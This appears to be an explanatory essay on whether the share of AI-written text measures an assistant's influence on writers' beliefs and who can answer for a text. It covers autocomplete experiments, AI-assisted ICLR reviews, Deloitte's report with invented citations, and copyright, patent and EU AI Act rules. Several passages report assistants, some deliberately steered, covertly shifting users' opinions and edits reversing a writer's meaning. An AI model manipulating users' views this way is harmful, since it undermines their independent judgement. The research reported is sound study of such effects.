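The assistants affected the writers' beliefs less than their posts. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). With a d of 0.2, the 64% in the previous comparison falls to about 56%. Judging these writers' opinions by their posts would therefore have overestimated how much the assistant had changed their minds.

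Accepting whole sentences from the model explains only part of the change in the posts. The model's complete sentences supported the intended side 86% of the time, so replacing 11.5% of a typical control post with them would move its score by roughly 0.1, about a third of the actual difference. The rest must have come from sentences that people wrote partly or entirely themselves.

Haste also explains part of the difference. Posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. Five minutes is enough time to write five sentences without rushing, so even fairly careful writers produced different posts.

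The assistant didn't necessarily have the most influence on the people with the highest shares, because people accepted more suggestions when they already agreed with it. An enthusiast for social media could have accepted 80% of a favourable post from the assistant and kept the same opinion, while a sceptic could have accepted two phrases and become less sceptical. The data can't show how common each case was, because Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier opinions only after the task, and the assistant seems to have affected those answers too.

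Asking the writers would not have helped much in detecting the assistant's influence. Only 10% of those whose opinion the suggestions supported disagreed that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable, and only 30% of those whose opinion they opposed did. About a third of the writers who got supporting suggestions and a fifth of those who got opposing ones thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

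### Influence at a share of zero

Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing. One group wrote without help, another saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and a third read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing.

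People who had the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side than the control group on a five-point scale. The fixed list had a weaker effect, even though the people who read it saw the model's arguments.

Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions, whose machine-written share would be zero. If this result holds, an overseer can't treat a low share, or even a share of zero, as a sign that the tool didn't affect the writer's opinions.

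Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes the result as Dolan does, but Williams-Ceci's own words to Dolan are less precise. She said that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could mean only that the average shifted with those people included. Participants also chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who refused may have differed from the control group from the start. If they refused because they disagreed with the suggestions, as many people did in the earlier experiment, the comparison would tend to understate the tool's influence on them.

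The second experiment avoided one weakness of the 2023 study by measuring opinions weeks before the writing task. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. People's opinions moved from their earlier answers towards the side the suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not.

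The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the suggestions were biased and told others afterwards, but neither made a difference. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted in Scientific American. A label giving the AI share of a text would probably protect the writer even less, since it doesn't show which way the tool is biased.

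Both experiments measured only short-term effects. A half-point shift in opinion could fade within days, or it could grow if the person used the same tool every day.

### How writing could change a writer's mind

Psychologists have several explanations for why changing what people write can change what they think, and these imply different things about the share.

According to self-perception theory, people work out their own opinions partly from what they have said and done. The columnist rereads her paragraph favouring rent control and concludes that she must support it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, she notices that the paragraph doesn't match her opinion, feels uncomfortable, and changes her opinion to fit.

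In both of these, the finished text persuades the writer, so a larger share of one-sided AI text could well mean more influence. But the relationship might reverse at very high shares. If she had accepted the entire column with one click, she might regard it as the machine's opinion and draw no conclusions about her own.

A third explanation, biased scanning, is that suggestions bring one side's arguments to mind and make them easier to recall than the other side's. The writer only has to read the suggestions for this to happen, so it could explain a shift among people who accepted none. It also implies that an overseer should count the suggestions a writer saw instead of the words she kept.

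A suggestion may also persuade the writer because it contains a good argument they hadn't thought of. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed list of arguments had less effect than the autocomplete. Jakesch and colleagues add that arguments should persuade people gradually, whereas the posts in their experiment leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. They also consider social pressure, since most participants thought the assistant was knowledgeable and had expertise, but few comments suggested that participants felt obliged to agree with the assistant.

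Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. Several mechanisms could operate at once, and the share of machine-written text would then capture only part of the influence.

### An ordinary chatbot

The assistants in these experiments had instructions or settings that made them take a side. A commercial writing tool usually has no such instruction, though it may still lean one way on a given question without its developer knowing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that nobody had told to take a side.

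The researchers asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with access to the chatbot, which they could use however they liked. Twelve of the 55 refused to use it for the essay. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, including those who had barely used the chatbot. These people said AI had generated less than 40% of their text, and their chat records supported this. The other 27 were heavy users.

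The light users' essays were similar in meaning to the control group's. The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster of their own, and the proportion that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher than in the control group. This increase is relative, so if 40% of the control essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

There was little sign of influence when the share was below 40%, and a lot when it was above. This is weaker evidence for the share than it first appears, because people chose their own level of use. Someone with no strong views about money and happiness has less reason to write the essay personally, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway.

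A fair comparison would be between all 55 people randomly assigned access and all 45 assigned none. If the light users took neutral positions as often as the control group, the increase across the 55 would be about 34%, half the headline figure. With groups this small, it would be hard to tell such an increase from chance. An AI model also classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their actual opinions. That is plausible, and heavy users felt their essays were less in their own voice. But the questionnaires covered attitudes to AI and writing, not money and happiness, so the trial didn't record those opinions. It therefore provides evidence about what people wrote, but almost none about whether the chatbot changed their minds.

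The share also doesn't distinguish steered models from ordinary ones. Two campaign leaflets could both be 60% machine-written, one by a model told to praise a candidate and the other by a model told only to write clearly. The first model's influence has a known direction that somebody chose. An ordinary model's lean is probably weaker and harder to spot, but Jakesch and colleagues point out that it could still add up, because people use such tools repeatedly and millions of them use the same one.

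### Edits to finished essays

A more cautious writer might finish a draft alone and then ask AI only to tidy it. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three AI models, then used software to measure how much each revision changed the draft's meaning.

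The students' own revisions moved a short distance in various directions. The models' revisions moved further and mostly in one direction, which the researchers interpret as a drift towards supporting self-driving cars.

Even a grammar edit can change an argument. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked to correct the grammar changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The new version reverses the student's reason but keeps the conclusion, so the sentence no longer makes sense.

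It is less clear how often this happens when a writer asks only for grammar corrections. In the main tests, the models also received the expert's comments on content and wording, which gave them good reason to change more than the grammar. When the researchers left out the comments, the edits shifted the essays much less. On one measure, the average shift fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for one model and from 0.033 to 0.012 for another. The label "minimal" edits is also misleading, because the instruction told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length.

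The students never saw these edits, so the edits can't have influenced what they believed. For a writer who does see them, the danger is approving a sentence without noticing that an edit has reversed its meaning. Someone who compared the two versions line by line would probably catch the change, whatever the AI share of the final text.

### Scores in peer review

Peer reviewers write about a paper and score it, so their reviews can show whether heavy AI use changes a person's judgement as well as their wording. They are also professionals whose reviews affect careers, so they are a more realistic test than paid volunteers writing about happiness.

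Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, sorted reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference into five levels, from fully human to fully AI-generated. Average scores rose with the level of AI involvement. Emi, whose company sells the detector, argues that reviewers must be handing over their judgement to AI, because scores should be the same at every level if reviewers were only using it to phrase their own opinions.

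That doesn't quite follow, because different people wrote the reviews at each level. A reviewer who is short of time or unsure of the subject may be more likely both to use AI and to score generously.

Abdulhai and colleagues studied papers that had one fully human review and one fully AI-generated review. Their abstract reports a full-point difference in scores, but the averages in the paper are 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a difference of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10.

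A gap of 0.3 is small next to the gap between human scores and those AI gives on its own. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI systems review 60 papers from the same conference. A GPT model gave an average score of 7.3 and a Claude model gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. So people who submitted reviews written entirely by AI still gave scores close to those of reviewers who wrote their own.

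Perhaps many of the reviewers chose the score first and had AI write the justification. They may also have used different models or asked for a harsher review. In any case, even when a review was entirely machine-written, the reviewer had not necessarily adopted the score an AI system would give.

The AI-generated reviews that Abdulhai and colleagues examined differed from human reviews more in content than in scores. They named reproducibility as a strength more than twice as often and named clarity about a third less often. Authors who revise their papers in response may therefore work on different things, even if their scores are about the same.

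Data from earlier years also suggest that human involvement reduces the effect on scores. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) estimated the AI share of individual reviews from word frequencies and counted those above 15% as AI-assisted. It compared reviews of the same paper, so differences in paper quality can't explain the results. AI-assisted reviews gave human-written papers scores 0.24 points higher than human reviews did. When GPT-4o reviewed human-written papers without a human, its scores were 1.6 points higher than those human reviewers gave at ICLR 2025.

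AI-assisted reviewers scored weak papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviewers did, while both groups gave strong papers about the same score. This difference doesn't show in an average across all papers, but it would matter more to a conference than the average because extra points could get a weak paper accepted. In a smaller analysis of ICLR 2024, *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) looked at pairs of reviews that gave the same paper different scores. The AI-assisted review had the higher score in 53.4% of pairs, which is close to an even split.

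Decisions by senior reviewers are the clearest sign that people don't just adopt a model's opinion. At ICLR, an area chair reads the reviews of a paper and writes a summary that recommends accepting or rejecting it. Sharma and colleagues found that, for papers with similar scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher if the area chair's summary was AI-assisted. But when GPT-4o wrote the summaries without a human, it was much harsher than the area chairs, accepting 44 of 230 papers where the conference had accepted 107.

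If AI assistance had pulled area chairs towards the model's own verdict, they should have rejected more papers, not fewer. They may have used other models, or used AI more often when they were accepting a paper. Whatever the reason, AI-written text in a summary would not have shown whether AI had influenced the decision, or in which direction.

Some evidence suggests that AI-written reviews are less useful for making decisions. For the 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human and AI-generated reviews, Baumann and colleagues found that human scores ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for scores from AI-generated reviews. Part of this gap could arise because area chairs paid more attention to reviews that sounded human, but the gap still suggests that an area chair who relied equally on both would lose some information.

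### Randomising the share

None of these studies randomly assigned the share of machine-written text. The experiments randomly assigned who had an assistant, and in some cases which side it took, but people then chose how much of its text to keep. The fixed list of arguments in Williams-Ceci's first experiment comes closest to testing the share, because it gave people the model's arguments without letting them insert its words. But it also changed when they read the arguments, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the share.

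An experiment could isolate the effect of the share by randomly assigning people to five groups. Researchers would measure everyone's opinions on a topic, then ask each person a few weeks later to write a ten-sentence post. Four groups would read the same nine suggestions from the same one-sided model. The software would insert none, three, six or all nine of them, depending on the group, and each person would write the remaining sentences. The fifth group would write without seeing any suggestions. All five groups would answer the same questions straight afterwards and again a month later.

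The difference between the group with no inserted sentences and the group that saw no suggestions would show the effect of reading suggestions. Differences among the other groups would show the effect of the share. If opinions shifted equally whether the software inserted none of the sentences or all nine, the share would be useless for measuring influence on beliefs, even if it described the posts well. Repeating the experiment with an ordinary model would show whether the result depends on steering.

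Forcing sentences into people's posts is artificial, and some people would disown those sentences. A gentler experiment would let people choose whether to use a suggestion, but randomly assign some to accept it with one key and others to retype it. The one-key group would presumably end up with more AI text, for a reason unrelated to their opinions. However, retyping might make people think harder about a suggestion, which would complicate the result.

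Either version would need a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d between two groups, an experiment needs roughly

people per group = 16 ÷ d²

The assistant's total effect on beliefs in the 2023 experiment was a d of about 0.2, which takes 400 people per group to detect. The difference in effect between a 30% share and a 60% share is probably no more than half as large. Detecting a d of 0.1 takes 1,600 people per group, or 8,000 for all five groups, about three times as many as Williams-Ceci's two experiments had together.

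## Does the share predict who can answer for the text?

Accountability needs its own test, because a writing tool can change a columnist's mind about rent control and still leave her able to defend her column. To be accountable for a text, someone must have had authority over it (the right to decide what it said), understood it, and had the time, access and permission to change it. Other people must also be able to find them afterwards and ask them to explain it.

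All four can hold when AI wrote nearly everything, as with the printer manual that the technician tested, corrected and signed.

Each condition can also fail in a text that people wrote almost all of. Suppose a volunteer writes a tennis club's newsletter and has a chatbot add one sentence about next year's fees, which only the committee can set. Nobody on the committee has approved that sentence. The nurse had authority over her leaflet, but she didn't understand the dose well enough to say why it was right. A benefits clerk may write a careful letter, but the office software adds an AI summary at the top that she can't edit. And if an employee adds one evacuation route from a chatbot to a council's flood guide, then leaves the job without telling anyone about it, there is nobody to ask about the route.

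The share is probably most relevant to whether the person answering for a text understands it. Writing a page about a subject usually teaches the writer something about it, but anyone can approve a page without understanding it. A share of zero doesn't guarantee understanding, though, since a minister can read out a speech on pensions that an adviser wrote and be unable to answer the first question about it.

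### Missing blame and misplaced blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could predict and control what it did. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It may then be unfair to blame either of them, and there is no one else to blame.

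A language model fits this description quite well. Its developer didn't choose the nurse's wrong dose and couldn't have predicted it. But a text usually does no harm until somebody uses it. The nurse had no control over what the chatbot wrote, but she could have looked up the dose before printing the leaflet. The argument for a gap is stronger when a program publishes its own output, as with the council's opening hours, because no person has a chance to stop it.

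The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem, in which the wrong person is blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. This could happen to the editor who must approve forty drafts in a morning. If AI wrote all forty, the share is 100% regardless of how long she has to read them or whether her firm blames her for a false one.

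One objection is that a named signatory can answer for machine-written text. A signatory who expects to take the blame has a reason to check the text, and readers know where to send complaints. Some signatures also carry legal duties.

However, a signature shows who will face the consequences, not whether that person understood the text, since signing takes a second however long the document is. The signature is valuable if the signatory had the time and knowledge to check the text. Otherwise, it mainly settles in advance whom the organisation will blame.

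### Does more AI text mean less ownership?

The closest experimental evidence concerns psychological ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own. Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, studied writers who received suggestions of a sentence or a whole paragraph at a time. According to later papers, the study found that longer suggestions can improve the writing but reduce the writer's sense of ownership.

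More recent experiments have logged how much of the AI's text people kept. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, had 176 people write an email without AI, a proposal for a product feature with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. People got suggestions one sentence at a time, and only when they asked for them. About 31% of the words in the proposals and 28% in the cover letters came from accepted suggestions. On a seven-point scale, people rated their sense of ownership 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email.

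The AI text may not explain all of that drop. People always wrote the email without AI, and they may care less about a made-up product proposal. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the kind of help from the effect of the kind of document.

A second comparison in the same experiment is evidence against the share as a predictor of ownership. Half of the participants supplied a sample of their writing, and the software prompted the model to imitate their style. This group's average AI share was about five percentage points higher than the other group's, and its average ownership was 0.43 points higher. Both averages include the email, where nobody had AI help, so the differences in the assisted documents were larger. For the cover letter, the difference in ownership was about 0.86 points.

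So the people whose writing contained more AI text felt more ownership of it, probably because it sounded like them. This is also a reason to be wary of using that feeling to measure accountability. Imitating someone's style doesn't help them understand a sentence, and it might make them less likely to question it.

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personalization Paradox*, found the opposite pattern with another kind of personalisation. They asked 46 people to read two articles and write an argumentative essay. For 24 of them, the AI based its suggestions only on passages they had highlighted, and for the other 22 it used the full articles. In the group with highlights, unchanged AI words made up 92% of the average essay, and average ownership was 3.72 out of 7. The figures for the other group were 71% and 4.80. The ownership scale is more relevant here than most because it included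 whether people felt "totally accountable for the text".

This supports the share as a predictor, but the group with highlights also made only about a third as many edits. Doing less work on the essay could explain their lower ownership just as well as the larger share of machine-written text could.

The results of the two experiments are also hard to reconcile if the share matters most. Participants' ownership ratings for their assisted documents averaged about 4.7 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where roughly 30% of the words came from AI, and 4.8 in Qin and colleagues', where 71% did. The comparison is loose because the tasks, people and questions were different.

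### Leading and approving

Other research suggests that people's sense of ownership depends more on how they work with AI than on how much of the text it writes. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which requiring writers to give the AI longer prompts restored some of their sense of ownership. The words of a prompt don't appear in the finished text, so the extra effort wouldn't lower the AI share.

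In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (August 2026), Wei, Subbiah and colleagues asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that didn't. People tended to disown work when they had only approved what the AI suggested. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one wrote. People felt the work was theirs when they had led it, gone back and forth with the AI, or rewritten its output. Some felt more ownership after rejecting a bad draft, because it showed them what they wanted.

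Only 42% of respondents said they definitely could have done the high-ownership task without AI, compared with 63% for the low-ownership task. The low-ownership tasks were often routine emails, lookups and formatting, while the high-ownership ones included illustrated books by people who couldn't draw. The survey didn't measure what share of the work AI did, but it presumably made most or all of the pictures in those books.

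These percentages are rough. The researchers recruited through their own networks and social media, and only 52 of the 117 people who began the survey completed it. Most respondents were highly educated and used AI heavily. With so few people, the gap between 42% and 63% is roughly a dozen answers. The survey is better evidence that people can rely heavily on AI and still report high ownership than of how often they do.

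Two small interview studies also suggest that the share of AI text is an incomplete measure of ownership. In *PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people replied to posts from online mental health communities, using a tool that could draft a reply or revise theirs. Ownership depended partly on how much text the AI supplied, but also on whether the person had decided what to say and had the final decision on how to say it. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025) drew on interviews with 18 creative writers and distinguished ownership of style, of ideas and of effort. A share based on words is at best a reasonable guide to ownership of style, since a novelist who lets AI rephrase every sentence may still have invented the whole plot.

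Feeling ownership is different from being accountable. One of Wei and colleagues' respondents, who barely understood a codebase made with AI, wrote "I don't even feel responsible for it". If that code exposed customers' addresses, the customers would still expect somebody to answer for it. Conversely, an amateur might feel that an AI-assisted guide to inheritance tax is entirely her own work but be unable to explain half of its rules.

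A sense of ownership could still plausibly affect accountability indirectly, because someone who doesn't feel responsible for a text has less reason to check it. But none of these studies tested whether people who felt less ownership missed more errors or gave worse explanations.

### The Deloitte report

A consulting report from 2025 shows how accountability can fail in a small part of a long text. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. After Deloitte delivered its final report in July, Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of, attributed to a colleague. The book does not exist (Paoli, 2025,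 *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said that just before finishing the report, its staff had used AI to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. They had also used AI earlier to analyse the system's code, but the employment department had approved that.

Deloitte put its name to the report, and one of its partners was responsible for the work, so it was always clear who should answer for the text. It is less clear who checked it. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology from its chief executive that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Perhaps someone did review the citations, but not in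 the way the firm's rules required.

The client had a chance to notice as well. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that its staff sent Deloitte a list of problems three days before the final report. The list included three footnote links that led to a "page not found" error. A dead link can indicate an invented source, but the staff listed these as formatting issues, along with a missing page number.

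Deloitte was slow to disclose the cause. When a journalist asked about the references on 22 August, the firm assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. In a draft press statement, it wrote that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". Five days later the journalist found that the report also included a quote from a judge that did not appear in the court's orders.

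Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) shows that Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance that the employment department knew the cause of the errors. The employment department objected that nobody had told it AI was the cause, and asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587. When Deloitte sent a corrected report in late September, its covering letter listed a new disclosure about the approved code tool, but none about the AI tools that had caused the errors.

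The consequences were modest. Deloitte repaid the final instalment, about 22% of the contract's original value, and a Senate committee questioned the department about the report. In December, Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025) relayed a report that the partner was "retiring" from the partnership.

The partner's departure doesn't fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone well, because a partner in charge of a project can decide how much checking it gets, which is a lot more control than Elish had in mind. The idea would fit better if the firm had blamed a junior employee told to run the citations through a chatbot just before the deadline, but Deloitte's letters don't blame anyone like that.

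Deloitte met three of the four conditions. It had authority over the text, could have changed it and could be called to explain it. It did not meet the fourth, understanding the text, at least for the invented sources and the court case.

It may have failed more widely. Deloitte maintains that the corrections don't affect its findings. But Rudge argues, in HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, that the firm replaced single fake references with several real ones, which suggests that the original claims had no clear source. Deloitte's first list of corrections lends this some support. Six footnotes had cited specific pages of one invented book, and the firm replaced all six with the same real chapter, without page numbers. Someone who had based six claims on that chapter would presumably have known which pages supported them.

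### What a share figure would have added

Deloitte gave no figure for the AI share, but its account allows a rough estimate. If a page averages 300 words, the 237-page report has about 71,000 words. It has more than 140 footnotes. If each has 25 words and the reference list is as long as all the footnotes together, the citations come to about 7,000 words. Even if AI regenerated all the citations, the share would be about 10%, since the shortened case summary would add little. This estimate assumes Deloitte disclosed all its uses of AI.

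A share of 10% would have been within the limits that many Chinese universities set for student theses. It would probably have reassured the department, whose staff had already treated the dead links in the footnotes as a formatting problem. The sentence "AI completed the citations" would have been far more useful, because staff would have known to check the citations.

Any share above zero would have been informative in this case, because the department had agreed to AI only for analysing code and could have asked why AI had been used in the text. But a yes or no on whether the text was partly machine-written would have prompted the same question, and neither the share nor that answer would have shown whether anyone at Deloitte had opened the sources.

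People who know where to look can still check poorly. After the errors became public, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations compiled a table of the footnotes and marked each source as accurate or in need of review. The department marked two footnotes as accurate even though they cite the same work on Dutch welfare, one as a book chapter and the other as a journal article. A further corrected version replaced Deloitte's September report in February 2026, according to the department's web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

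## Legal tests of human contribution

A judge can punish a lawyer for putting invented sources like Deloitte's into a court filing, whether AI wrote 10% of the filing or 90%. Copyright offices, patent examiners and data protection courts decide whether a person did enough in AI-assisted work, but none of the main rules they apply limits the share of machine-written text. These rules have different purposes, and only some aim to reduce risk.

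### Copyright

Copyright protects expression, such as the exact words of a story, but not the ideas behind it. It is meant to encourage people to create by letting them stop others from copying their work.

US copyright law requires a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office announced in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". Privacy World (2025), a law firm's blog, describes the test as human control over those elements and adds that prompts alone are not enough.

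The Office explains why using an AI-generated picture of a cat. The prompt described a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The AI system determined the cat's breed, colour and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper, which wasn't in the prompt. Most of the expression therefore came from the system, although the prompt supplied ideas. In the Office's view, revising the prompt fifty times doesn't change this, because the user is still only accepting or rejecting what the system produces. The Office limited this conclusion to current technology, so a tool that followed instructions much more exactly might lead to a different answer.

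People can control the expression in other ways. A poet who asks AI to fix the spelling in her poem keeps her rights because her own words remain in the output. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* emphasises that using AI as an aid does not remove a work's protection. A person who makes creative changes to AI output can also own those changes.

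The remaining route to copyright is selection and arrangement. The editor of an anthology of Victorian poems doesn't own the poems, but she can own her choice of them and their order. In February 2023 the Office applied the same idea to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic for which Kristina Kashtanova wrote the story and used the image generator Midjourney to make the pictures. It decided that copyright covered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual pictures.

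A text written almost entirely by AI can still receive some copyright protection. In 2024 the US Copyright Office registered Elisa Shupe's novel *AI Machinations*, which she wrote with heavy use of ChatGPT. The registration covers only her selection and arrangement of the AI text, so others may not copy the book as a whole but can probably reuse individual AI-written sentences.

In US copyright law, the more of a text AI wrote, the less of its wording the author can protect. A text written mostly by AI can still qualify for some protection, though, and even a small share of AI material may have to be disclosed. The Copyright Office's March 2023 registration guidance requires applicants to identify AI-generated material that is more than *de minimis* (more than trivial) and leave it out of their claim. The Office has explained that material passes this threshold if it would qualify for copyright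 had a person created it. A single original paragraph probably would, so a novelist would probably have to disclose a 150-word description by AI in a 100,000-word book, which is 0.15% of the text, but would not have to disclose a two-word chapter title.

At the opposite extreme, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright law requires a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. The case doesn't settle how much human involvement would have been enough, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no person was the author, and the appeals court refused to consider his later argument that building and using the system made him the author.

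*Allen v. Perlmutter* may come closer to settling the question. Jason Allen used at least 624 Midjourney prompts to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office refused to register it because he would not give up his claim to the parts Midjourney had generated. In August 2025, Allen asked a federal court in Colorado to overturn the refusal, and he filed a reply in January 2026, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. He compares his use of Midjourney to a photographer's use of a camera, while the Office argues that he is claiming expression that Midjourney created. Law360's running list of its coverage, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, showed no ruling in June 2026.

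Work alone doesn't earn copyright in the US, even the considerable work that Allen's 624 prompts must have taken. The Supreme Court established this in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory that took plenty of effort but almost no creativity to compile. An author who spends forty hours checking the facts in an AI-written book may therefore gain no rights in its wording, even though an overseer would value those hours more than anything else she did.

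The Beijing Internet Court gave more weight to prompts in *Li v. Liu* (2023), which concerned a picture of a young woman that Li had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Li had chosen and ordered the prompts, adjusted the settings and refined the result. The court found that these choices reflected Li's own aesthetic judgement and recognised Li as the author. It ordered a blogger who had used the picture without permission to pay Li 500 yuan (about $70).

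Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 goes further. If a computer generates a work that has no human author, the Act treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. The government consulted in December 2024 on removing this protection. As long as these rules differ, a story written entirely by AI from a detailed prompt could have no owner in the US but have one in China or Britain, even though the share of machine-written text is 100% in all three countries.

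### Patents

Under US patent law, only people can be inventors, and a person becomes one through "conception". The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) quotes court decisions that explain the term. The inventor must have "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or research plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that a person with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research or experiment, and the inventor must be able to describe it in detail.

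Inventorship depends on who conceived the invention, regardless of who wrote the patent application. Inventors often leave the writing to a patent attorney, so an application may contain hardly a sentence by the named inventor. The same test would apply if AI wrote the whole document instead of the attorney.

For a while, patent examiners compared human and AI contributions. Under guidance the patent office issued in February 2024, they decided whether a person had contributed enough to an AI-assisted invention by using a test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a case about when several people count as joint inventors. The test requires each person to contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work. The contribution must also be "not insignificant in quality" compared with the whole invention and go beyond explaining what experts already know.

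The test compared a person's contribution with the whole invention, so it measured a kind of proportion, probably the closest any of these rules has come to a human share. That proportion was based on the invention's substance, so one sentence that solved the central problem could count for more than fifty pages of routine detail.

In November 2025 the office withdrew that guidance, saying it had applied the joint-inventor test incorrectly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Scraps Biden-Era AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance* (2025). An AI system can't be an inventor, so one person working with AI has no joint inventor to be compared with. The new guidance therefore keeps that test only for comparing people with each other. It treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and applies the ordinary test of conception. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers,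 point out that both versions rest on the same court decisions. They see the new one as an instruction to examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

The USPTO's new guidance leaves a difficult case open. Suppose an engineer asks a model for a quieter hand dryer and the model proposes a nozzle with eleven angled slots. She had only a general goal before reading the answer, but now she can describe every slot. The USPTO says that AI may "generate ideas" and still be a tool of the person who conceived the invention, but it doesn't explain whether she conceived the nozzle or only learned of it from the model. Examiners normally presume that an application names the right inventor, so the question is more likely to come up years later, when a competitor challenges the patent.

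Patent law's test of conception is more relevant to oversight than copyright's test of authorship, because someone who can explain every part of a dryer probably understands it. But an inventor can conceive a dryer without building one, so even a valid patent is no evidence that anyone checked whether the motor overheats.

### Published text in the EU

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations and professionals to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text went through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

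This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) that lawmakers did not postpone it, though they did postpone a related duty for makers of AI systems to put machine-readable marks in their output. Makers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the related duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

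The exemption depends heavily on what counts as review. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and quick approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content don't qualify. For example, the Commission says an article needs a label if AI generates it, another AI system edits it and a person then checks only the grammar.

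An official who has properly reviewed a storm warning can therefore issue it without a label, even if AI wrote all of it. Now suppose the nurse had pasted the chatbot's sentence about the dose into a leaflet on the hospital's public website. AI would have written less than 1% of the leaflet, but the hospital would probably have had to label it, because public health is a matter of public interest and nobody had checked the dose. In a similar example in the guidelines, AI had altered only parts of an article comparing the effects of diets on a disease.

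The exemption also stops applying if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. If an editor approved an article that was 40% machine-written, and a tool then rewrote one paragraph and raised the share to 41%, the publisher would have to label the article or review it again. The increase would look unimportant to anyone tracking the share, even though nobody had read the new paragraph.

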